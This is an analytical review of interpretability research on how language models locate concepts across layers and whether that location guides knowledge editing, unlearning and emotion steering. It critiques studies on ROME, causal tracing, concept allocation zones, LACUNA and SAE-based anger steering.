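One reason is that a feature combining several others can only be computed after them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which depends on earlier features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge".

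The same order also forces models to repeat work. Suppose a model works out in layer 20, at the token "publisher", that publishers sell books. Attention in layer 10 at a later token can't use this fact, because it only has access to what the stream at "publisher" contained by layer 10. To use the fact in layer 10, the model has to compute it again at the later token. An edit to the computation at "publisher" may not change the one at the later token.

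Later layers also tend to make smaller changes to a stream that already contains most of the relevant information. In one experiment listed in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), researchers removed up to half of a model's layers with only a small loss in its ability to predict text. In another, the second half of the layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 contributed far less than the first half. According to *Write Back the $\Delta$* (2026), the middle layers tend to make small updates that keep the direction of the stream, while later ones can shift the prediction towards more generic words. Because of this redundancy, a concept will probably survive a change to one layer. The experiments don't prove this for every concept, since average prediction scores could hide the loss of a rare one.

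### Layers that undo each other

Layers can also refine a representation by removing part of what earlier layers wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

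Models learn this correction during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. The next layer fully cancels some directions and reinforces a smaller set of others. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. On this view, a feature found in one layer may be gone a layer later, which might explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature far beyond its normal strength to steer a model.

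This could also affect ROME. ROME finds its new value by running the rest of the model, so the value already compensates for whatever the later layers remove on the prompts used for the edit. On other prompts, those layers might remove more or less of it. Patrawala and colleagues found that corrections vary with context, increasing by about one per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. GPT-2 models don't show this pattern, so Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL couldn't have revealed the problem. Measuring how much of ROME's value remains after the next layer on new prompts would show how serious it is.

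### Combining concepts first, choosing words later

Different layers can also use the same concept for different purposes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer models and measured the angle between each layer's contribution and the direction of the word the model eventually predicted. At 0° a contribution directly supports that word, and at 90° it has no effect on it.

Attention contributions stayed between 75° and 96° in every layer. MLP contributions stayed near 85° for most of the network, then fell to about 55° over the last four layers. On average, the eventual answer moved into first place and stayed there from around layer 9, but at 39% of positions this happened only in the last layer. The models mostly kept what earlier layers had built and added the answer as new content, instead of converting the earlier content into the answer.

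Oskin argues that the separation is useful because attention averages information across positions, and if that information already contained predictions for the next word, the predictions would blur into each other. To test this, Oskin rotated attention's value vectors by 10° towards the output directions. This did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated values and attention didn't mix them, the difference almost disappeared.

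If larger models work similarly, an edit in the late layers could change which words a model writes about publishers without changing the information that earlier layers combine. The model might then give a new definition of a publisher and still treat Victoria University Press as one under the old definition. This is only a possibility, because Oskin's models have about 125 million parameters and the measurements concern predictions in general.

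### Measuring a concept in every layer

Causal tracing starts from one prompt and one answer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) instead compares many texts that differ in a concept, such as credible and non-credible statements, and measures how far apart their representations are in each layer. The paper's second version (August 2026) covers 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence.

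For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of texts and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The separation at layer $l$ is

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(l)} - \bar h_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the average vectors of the two groups, $A$ and $B$. The matrices $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ describe how the vectors vary within each group, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the variance over all dimensions. The same distance gives a smaller separation when the groups are more spread out. If the averages are 3 units apart and the total variance of each group is 4, the separation is $3/\sqrt{4} = 1.5$.

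This measure is rough because it counts spread in every direction, including directions unrelated to the difference between the groups. As Henry acknowledges, two layers with the same score can therefore differ in how easily a classifier could tell the groups apart.

The separation curve often has several peaks, though many researchers treat the layer with the highest separation as the concept's location. Henry divides the curve at the low points between peaks and calls each stretch a concept allocation zone, finding an average of 2.20 zones per concept-model pair. In GPT-2 XL, for example, credibility has a small peak at layer 9 and its main one at layer 45 of 48. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12 of 24. Removing the concept's direction at these peaks reduced separation by 46.5% and 77.5%.

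The number of zones depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Henry's cut-off is 0.5% of the highest separation. For the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, this gives ten zones, but a cut-off of 10% leaves seven, one per concept. Every layer belongs to a zone by construction, so the single zone for causation in GPT-2 XL spans all 48 layers.

Still, the direction for a concept can differ considerably from one peak to another. Across 34 cases with a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. For random directions, it would be about 0.02. A steering vector taken from one peak may therefore be a poor match for the concept at another.

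It isn't clear whether these are separate features or one direction that gradually turns. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), describes directions that rotate while the concept is forming and then settle. Directions taken just after a zone worked better than those from its peak in 69% of 493 comparisons. But when Henry compared them with directions from a similar depth, they did better in only 53% of cases, which was not a statistically significant advantage. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a deeper layer rather than from the direction having settled.

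### Redundant and sparse encoding

In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the concept's direction persisted through the later layers, and removing it worked about equally well at different depths. Henry calls this redundant encoding. The best place to suppress a concept in these models was after the zone where it forms, because late interventions did the least damage to the model's other abilities. Before the main analysis, Henry had predicted that the best place would be the middle of the zone, where the model is still forming the concept. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma, which have sparse encoding.

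The redundant models are also older, so the difference may have nothing to do with encoding itself. Henry adds that they use absolute position encoding while the newer ones use rotary encoding, but this can't be the full explanation, since Pythia uses rotary encoding too. An engineer also can't yet tell from the separation curve which group a new model belongs to. The first version of the paper implied this was possible, but the second withdraws the claim.

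That is one of several retractions. The first version reported that concepts form in a similar order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473. The new analysis gives 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Henry also no longer claims that a concept switches abruptly from one encoding to another between peaks, or that the data show how instruction tuning moves concepts. None of the paper's seven predictions is confirmed. A companion study with 17 concepts found partial support for three of the predictions, including the one about intervention depth.

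A more serious problem is that the main test is partly circular. Henry defines a concept's location by the distance between two groups, then removes the direction that separates them and measures how much the distance shrinks. The distance has to shrink in the layer where the direction is removed, so only the effect that lasts to the final layer is informative. In a small test of the models' predictions, intervening at a peak suppressed the concept no more than a matched control did. All the texts for the seven concepts also came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the curves partly reflect how that model portrays credibility or causation. The results reasonably support the claim that concepts occupy many layers, but they are weak evidence about which layer an editor should choose.

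### How a concept's circuit forms and fades

A map of a concept also goes out of date when the model continues to learn. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They gave made-up names to 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog" and "love", and trained models on 3,075 simple facts about them. They then trained the same models on unrelated biographies, which made the models forget much of what they had learned.

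For each concept, the researchers looked for a concept circuit, a small set of connections inside the model that together predict everything the model has learned about the concept. They scored every connection by its estimated effect on the model's answers, then kept the highest-scoring ones until the circuit alone achieved at least 70% of the full model's performance. Such a circuit can run through many layers, whereas ROME edits a single MLP matrix.

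As the models learned, the circuits quickly became denser, using more of the possible connections, until their density levelled off after about five passes through the data. During training on biographies, density rose briefly and then declined. Yao and colleagues suggest that the old circuits temporarily become entangled with the new material before they weaken.

In GPT-2 Large, concepts with denser circuits were both learned better and forgotten more, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.46. Yao and colleagues see this as a trade-off between strong learning and stability. But the way they calculate the two quantities makes them rise and fall together:

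$$\text{learning} = s_1 - s_0, \qquad \text{forgetting} = s_1 - s_2$$

Here $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the model's average scores for the right answers before learning, after learning and after the biographies. Because both formulas contain $s_1$, learning and forgetting would be perfectly correlated if all concepts had the same low $s_0$ and the same low $s_2$, even if strong learning didn't make a concept any less stable.

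A practical test provides better evidence that density is related to forgetting. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large facts about real recent events, then mixed the training examples for a few of the concepts into the biographies. Accuracy on the earlier facts was 22.5% after they repeated the 1% of concepts with the densest circuits, compared with 11.8% after they repeated a random 1%.

### Learning related concepts together

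Yao and colleagues also tested whether concepts interfere with each other. They trained each target concept together with 100 others that were closely, moderately or weakly related to it. For Llama-3.1-8B they used 20 others, because with 100 the task was too easy to show much difference. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the right answer for the target.

| Model | Closely related | Moderately related | Weakly related |
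|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 57.5 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 82.8 | 88.1 |

In every model, a concept was harder to learn alongside closely related concepts. Shared words don't fully explain this. When Yao and colleagues removed all overlap between the words in the answers, GPT-2 Large still did 11.6 percentage points worse with closely related concepts than with weakly related ones, about 60% of the original gap. The circuits of closely related concepts also tended to share more connections, which suggests that the concepts compete for the same parts of the model. This is a correlation, though, and sharing connections might also be useful.

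In the 8B model, the gap was largest in the middle of training and then narrowed. Yao and colleagues conclude that larger models learn related concepts more slowly but eventually learn them nearly as well. The final gap was only 1.6 points with 100 companions, but it was still almost 11 points with 20.

Learning related knowledge first can also help a model. When GPT-2 Large learned synonyms and antonyms, its average score for the right answers was 64% higher if it had first trained on categories, such as "a dog is an animal", than if it had trained for the same amount on biographies. Learning what things are like and what they are for helped the model learn categories later, but the reverse order helped much less.

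## Whether knowing the location helps the edit

ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, which rewrite weights in the layers that causal tracing picks out. They rely on the assumption that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, which did not hold when *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested it one fact at a time. If the assumption held for concepts, an engineer could trace "publisher" and edit the layers with the strongest effects.

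### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and measured two things for each fact in each layer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when they restore the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

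Each $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. For the Space Needle, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would give a tracing effect of 0.5. The rewrite score does the same for an edit. It divides the rise in the probability of the new, false answer by the largest rise possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

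At layer 6 (counting from one), where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were slightly harder to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, the correlation should be positive. For many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%.

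The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures exaggerate the contrast a little because ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with three other editing methods, GPT-2 XL, and facts from zsRE, and with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

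Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, which show strong tracing effects in the layers where ROME works well. That agreement disappears for individual facts, so tracing a fact doesn't help an engineer choose which layer to edit.

### The one problem where location helped

Causal tracing restores a correct answer, while ROME installs a false one, so the two may simply be too different to compare. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more editing problems. Suppose the fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

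| Editing problem | Subject's name in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual problem) | Intact | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the answer the model gives under noise likely |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact forcing | Corrupted with noise | Make "Spain" likely |

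In the four new problems, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing is the problem most like causal tracing, and it has little practical use because nobody needs to correct a model's answers about a scrambled name. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. Tracing was also no real help with erasure, where knowing a fact's location ought to be most useful.

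### How an edit overrides what other layers add

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream makes this plausible because every layer adds to the same vector. Suppose layer 17 contributes 5 points to the model's score for "Spain". An edit at layer 6 that leads to 8 extra points for "Sweden" can outweigh that contribution, even though layer 17 is unchanged. ROME is well suited to this because its new value already compensates for what later layers do.

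Tracing therefore shows where information passes during recall, while editing shows where a change can redirect the answer. Hase and colleagues still find the result surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. They also credit tracing with one useful hint about which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

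Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked at what had changed inside GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B after an edit. They split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from the attention and MLP parts of each layer, and compared these before and after:

$$\Delta C_{\ell,c}(y) = C^{\text{edit}}_{\ell,c}(y) - C^{\text{base}}_{\ell,c}(y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $c$ is either attention or the MLP, and $y$ is the old or the new answer. They compared successful with failed edits to try to isolate the changes that make an edit work. ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing all showed a similar pattern. Attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the extra support for the new answer, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers together suppressed the old one. After ROME and MEMIT edits, attention is probably passing on what the edited MLPs write.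 So the layers that contribute most to the new answer can differ from the ones the engineer edited.

Cao and colleagues used this pattern to choose layers for MEGA, a steering method that changes attention outputs and the residual stream while the model runs. On 120 CounterFact edits, MEGA averaged 0.96 over five measures on GPT-2 XL and 0.95 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 for ROME. Most of that lead comes from two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the edited fact. SAKE, an earlier steering method that always intervenes in the last layer, is a better comparison. It scored 0.93 and 0.91.

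On a second dataset, which also tests the consequences of edits, MEGA and SAKE tied at 0.50 on GPT-2 XL. On Llama-2-7B, MEGA scored 0.42, ahead of SAKE's 0.39 but behind ROME's 0.50. The best range of layers for MEGA differed between models and datasets, so part of its small advantage over SAKE may come from trying several ranges. Cao and colleagues give a useful description of how edits take effect, but only weak evidence that the description leads to better edits.

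### The best layer depends on the method

A very small model allows a more thorough comparison of layers. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained Pythia-31M, a six-layer model with 31 million parameters, entirely on artificial facts. Each of 120,000 subjects had six relationships, and the value for each was drawn at random from 400 options. They then fine-tuned every possible subset of the layers, changing the MLPs, the attention parts or both.

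Training the MLP or the attention part of a single layer was enough to change one fact. With ten facts the choice mattered more, and the model kept most of its other knowledge when the researchers trained the first or last MLP, or the last attention part. Causal tracing pointed to the first MLP at the subject's position, which was the best place to edit with ROME, but it didn't reveal the advantage of fine-tuning the last layers. The match between tracing and ROME doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it concerns the best layer on average, not the best layer for each fact.

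Iofinova and Alistarh also made the model forget a whole relationship, which is closer to a concept edit, by training it to give the same value for every subject. Its accuracy on everything else fell from about 95% to between 70% and 80%, even though it could have learned to give one fixed answer whenever the relationship came up.

In another version of the data, two relationships always had matching values. After full fine-tuning erased the first, the model could still answer almost all questions about the second, and those answers revealed the values it had supposedly forgotten. With smaller, low-rank updates, the second relationship either mostly disappeared or survived almost entirely, depending on which layers were trained. The choice of layers can therefore determine how far an edit spreads to related knowledge, which matters more for a concept than for a single fact.

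### Editing where the model looks up a fact

Causal tracing may also single out the wrong components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish looking up a fact from extracting it. When a model processes an athlete's name, certain MLPs add the athlete's sport to the stream, and later components turn that information into an answer. Tracing measures only the effect on the answer, so it can favour the extraction step. An edit there may leave the original fact in the stream, where a different kind of question can still retrieve it.

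To find the lookup step, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer, and picked the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only the MLPs in those layers. On multiple-choice questions, which had a different format from the training prompts, choosing the layers this way beat the other ways of choosing a location by more than 40 percentage points.

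Editing the lookup layers also made relearning harder. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The comparison also included edits to randomly chosen MLPs and to all MLPs, so training MLPs in general doesn't explain the advantage. Edits guided by tracing did no better than training the whole model, and often worse, which supports Hase and colleagues.

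However, the location mattered much less in the task most like a concept edit. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, editing one sport at a time, most choices of location performed about equally well. Relearning isn't a fair test of this edit, because a model that relearns basketball as the sport of half the athletes can reasonably guess the same about the rest. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again gave better results on multiple-choice questions, but hardly any old answers returned, whichever components the researchers had edited. The evidence for the relearning advantage therefore comes only from tests with a few dozen athletes and three possible sports.

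### What a successful edit says about location

Researchers also use edits to infer where a concept is located. If changing a few components makes a model more truthful, they may take this as evidence that truthfulness is located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where this evidence looks very strong but is misleading.

Wang and Veitch started from an existing method for Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers, then adds a steering vector to each of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They compared this with steering 16 randomly chosen heads, using 16 different random selections, and confirmed that the method worked much better.

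They then replaced the steering vectors with the best edits they could find, by training the model to prefer true answers to false ones while allowing changes only at chosen heads. In each layer, the edit takes the form

$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $r$ is the stream without the edit, $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $S$ is the set of chosen heads. $W_h$ is the matrix that writes head $h$'s output into the stream. Training sets $b_h$, which gives the direction of the change, and $a$, which determines how strongly to apply it to a given input.

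With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training across all heads, but random sets of 16 were often just as good, so the result doesn't confirm the location. Even one head could be enough. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 matched training across all heads, and none of the 5 had an accurate classifier. The random heads had probably done badly at first because the classifiers and the steering vectors came from the same data, so a head with a poor classifier was likely to have a poor vector too.

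Location made some difference, since the other 19 single heads did worse. But if several unrelated places pass the same test, passing it doesn't show that any one of them stores the concept. An optimised edit can also introduce the wanted behaviour from its own training data, whatever the head did before. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may be more closely tied to the probabilities the model assigns to answers than to the text it writes.

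### Personal data planted in known weights

Nobody knows where a model stores knowledge it learned naturally, so a failed edit may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Two groups avoided this problem by planting knowledge in weights they chose.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They first trained all of each model's weights on the 90% of the pairs that it should keep. Next they trained it on the remaining 10%, updating only a random tenth of its MLP value vectors, the vectors that an MLP combines to form its output. Finally they tried to remove that 10% by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

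Knowing the true location made no statistically significant difference to unlearning. For each of four unlearning methods, Lee and colleagues plotted forgetting against retention and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. With NPO, a method that treats the unwanted answers as negative examples, the area on Llama was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the random one. All the differences had p-values above 0.3. Five runs per setting can't prove that the two locations work equally well, but the differences were small, and neither location was consistently better.

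Lee and colleagues also directly trained each MLP's output to match that of a model that had never learned the unwanted pairs. Changing the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true vectors. Changes in one place can apparently compensate for knowledge stored in another, much as Hase and colleagues suggested for edits.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about location in *LACUNA*. They used further pretraining to teach OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers of invented people. They divided the 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model, because the models didn't memorise enough of the data with 1% or 2%. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary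 text could change all of them. Three groups supplied the data to forget and the other three supplied the data to keep.

The localization score is the chance that a random weight from the forget groups shows more sign of the edit than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no precision. The table gives results for e-mail addresses in the 7B model. The two middle columns show the percentage of tokens that the model still predicted correctly, and the last column shows the change in its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in percentage points.

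| Method | Localization score | Data to forget | Data to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights OracleGrad, a simple gradient method, should change, so its high localization score is expected and its other results are more informative. MemFlex seems to match OracleGrad, but its model's probability for the data it should have kept fell to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad.

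Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other people's personal data and prompted them repeatedly for the forgotten records. This attack recovered many e-mail addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite having almost no precision, but this came with a large loss of general ability in the 7B model.

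These results don't directly contradict Lee and colleagues, because neither group ran the experiment that would settle whether knowing the location helps. LACUNA doesn't test the same gradient method on an equally large random set of weights, so OracleGrad's success could come partly from its training objective. Lee and colleagues included that control but didn't test whether the knowledge returned after further training. Their model had also learned the pairs to keep with all its weights, including the ones they later changed. A known location is especially useful in LACUNA because the records to keep have their own weights, which an edit limited to the forget groups can't change.

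### From planted records to natural concepts

Unlike a concept, a driver's license number is arbitrary, belongs to one person, and implies almost nothing else. Natural training updates all the weights at once, and the circuits of closely related concepts tend to share connections. Even a perfect map of "publisher" would probably include weights that the model also uses for "newspaper" and "author", so restricting an edit to the map wouldn't protect those related concepts as it protects the other records in LACUNA. Boglioni and colleagues also note that ordinary models may not store memories in well-defined places.

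Planted data may make existing methods look worse than they are. LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random over most of the model, which removes any natural structure that a method might otherwise use. A method that fails on LACUNA could still do better on knowledge whose location was set by ordinary training. AlphaEdit also could not have found most of the scattered weights, because it rewrites only certain MLP matrices in a few layers, but Boglioni and colleagues found that precision was no better within the parts each method can edit.

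Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified weight vectors associated with hundreds of concrete concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder for attackers to recover. This is stronger evidence of where knowledge is stored than a successful optimised edit, because disabling a vector adds no new behaviour. It still doesn't show that the vectors contain the whole concept, and natural concepts have no planted answer to check the vectors against.

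## Strengthening "anger" by four methods

Researchers have to judge an edit that strengthens an emotion by the text the model writes, because the edit adds no fact they can check with a question. Han and colleagues compared four ways of strengthening anger, happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust and fear in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts describe a situation, such as finding an old family photo album, and end with words such as "You feel".

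### The four operations

Each method works on one layer at a time.

| Method | Change | What the researchers need first |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron editing | $w_i \to \beta w_i$ | The neurons $i$ that favour the word "anger" |
| Fine-tuning | $W \to W_{\mathrm{sft}}$ | 1,200 training sentences per emotion |
| SAE feature | $c_k \to C$ | The feature $k$ that stands for anger |
| Steering vector | $h \to h + \gamma v$ | Sentences with and without the emotion |

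Here $w_i$ is the activation of one MLP neuron, $W$ is the MLP's second matrix, $c_k$ is the strength of one SAE feature, and $v$ is the steering vector. The constants $\beta$, $C$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the edit. Multiplying a neuron by $\beta$ has the same effect as multiplying its column of $W$, so Han and colleagues group neuron editing with fine-tuning as indirect methods. SAE feature editing and steering are direct because they write into the residual stream.

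To find the neurons, the researchers give the model a prompt that "anger" would answer and calculate an attribution score for each neuron:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n_i) = w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

$P(\alpha w_i)$ is the probability of "anger" when the neuron has a fraction $\alpha$ of its normal activation. The integral equals $P(w_i) - P(0)$, the increase in probability from raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level. The researchers approximate it in 20 steps and keep 400 to 500 neurons that score highly across many prompts.

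They rank SAE features by an estimate that takes less computation, $c_k\,\partial P/\partial c_k$, which uses the slope at one point instead of adding up slopes along a path. For answers of several tokens, they use the model's loss in place of the probability. The right feature was among the top ten for about 80% of the sentences they sampled. To identify it, they set each candidate to a very high value, such as 100, and read what the model writes. When the anger feature is set that high, the model repeats "anger". This takes much less computation than the usual procedure, in which another language model reads many passages that activate a feature and proposes a name for it.

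### Success in different layers

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each edit succeeded. Layers are numbered from zero, and a dash means the researchers report no SAE result.

| Model and layer | SAE | Steering | Neurons | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 73.48 | 61.73 | 46.56 | 36.19 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 97.54 | 82.76 | 34.48 | 25.62 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | – | 100 | 37.93 | 38.91 |
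| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 95.57 | 47.29 | 48.28 | 26.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | – | 98.52 | 45.32 | 26.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | – | 100 | 45.81 | 33.50 |

Where the researchers found SAE features, these did best for some emotions but not all. For happiness at layer 30 of Llama, steering succeeded on 84% of prompts and the SAE feature on 65%. For anger, steering succeeded on 46.80% and the SAE feature on 76.35%.

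Han and colleagues label all these figures as averages, and those for layer 30 of Llama are averages over the six emotions. But every other figure in the table corresponds, within rounding, to a whole number of prompts out of 203, the test set size implied by the scores for anger. An average over six emotions would rarely come out that way, so the remaining rows may describe a single emotion. If so, the drop in SAE success from layer 20 to layer 30 could be due to the change in the emotions tested as well as the change of layer.

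The researchers also report that the edits hardly affected general abilities, and even raised Llama's average score on five benchmarks. That improvement comes entirely from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, where the unedited model scored 60% and all four edited versions scored between 75% and 79%. Such a jump after four unrelated edits suggests an error in the original score. The average on the other four benchmarks fell after every edit, most with the SAE feature (from 64.2% to 61.6%).

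### What an ineffective edit would score

GPT-4 rated how strongly the original and edited texts expressed the target emotion, and an edit counted as a success if the edited text got the higher rating. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the ratings to offset GPT-4's tendency to favour one position. People checked 800 of the verdicts and agreed with about 92% of them.

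If an edit changed the text at random without making it angrier, the edited text would get the higher rating about as often as the original, so the edit would succeed a little under half the time, depending on the number of ties. An edit that never changed the text would score close to zero. Neuron editing and fine-tuning stayed below 50% in every layer of both models, so these results give no evidence that either method strengthened emotions. Steering also fell below 50% in layer 24 of Gemma. Fine-tuning for anger at layer 30 of Llama reached only 15.27%, so it mostly left the rating unchanged or lowered it. A random change of equal size would have provided a proper baseline.

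The score also measures only the requested emotion, so an edit for anger that raised disgust just as much would count as a full success. That could easily happen when two emotions have similar directions. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes a speech model in which the directions for different high-energy emotions were almost as similar as the directions for a single emotion measured on different speakers. Steering gave the expected result for only one of the four emotions tested, the one whose direction differed clearly from the others.

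Steering a model towards anger can also make its text incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that steering moved the tone towards joy or anger as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled profanity. Han and colleagues guarded against this when they chose the strength of their edits, by checking for repetition and for text to which a language model assigns low probability. However, they asked GPT-4 only about emotion.

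### Why steering worked without a feature

Han and colleagues found features for all six emotions in layers 20 and 30 of Llama and layer 24 of Gemma. They found none in layer 5 of Llama, and only a sadness feature in layers 5 and 15 of Gemma. They conclude that early layers haven't yet formed these concepts. Yet steering worked best in those layers, succeeding on 98.52% to 100% of prompts.

One possible reason is that their search works better in late layers. It looks for a feature that, when amplified, makes the model repeat an emotion word. Near the end of the model, a feature's direction translates almost directly into words. After layer 5 of Llama, 26 more layers transform that direction before the model produces a word, so amplifying a feature related to anger might not produce a recognisable one.

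A steering vector also doesn't depend on a single feature for anger. It captures the average difference between the two sets of sentences, which may combine many weak features. In an early layer, these could be features for words that are common in angry text. Adding them at every position might affect the model much as a prompt full of angry words would, and later layers could then build the concept from them. Researchers could test this by making the vector from the same sentences with their words shuffled. If it worked just as well, the layer 5 vector would be adding information about vocabulary rather than a finished concept of anger.

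Either way, success at layer 5 doesn't show that the model stores anger there. Hase and colleagues drew the same distinction for facts.

### A word or a meaning?

According to Han and colleagues, neuron editing only makes the word "anger" more likely, while an SAE feature strengthens the concept. To support this, they strengthened anger after the prompt "Your morning starts with your favorite breakfast. You feel" and averaged the probabilities of certain words over the next 20 tokens. The table converts their figures into multiples of the original probability.

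| Words | Original probability, per million | Neurons | SAE | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 0.91 | 7.3 | 1,107 | 9.2 |
| rage, irritation, fury, mad | 2.57 | 1.8 | 220 | 8.8 |
| frustration, argument, resentment, yelling | 0.61 | 0.99 | 54 | 20 |
| calmness, joy, contentment, happy | 1,390 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| banana, laptop, galaxy, violin | 2.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Editing the neurons made "anger" about seven times as likely and didn't change the probability of related words. The probability of synonyms nearly doubled, although the researchers say it didn't increase. The generated text fits their account better than these figures do. After neuron editing, the model still described someone who feels great and is ready for the day, without using the word "happy". With the SAE feature, it described someone frustrated by a lack of sleep.

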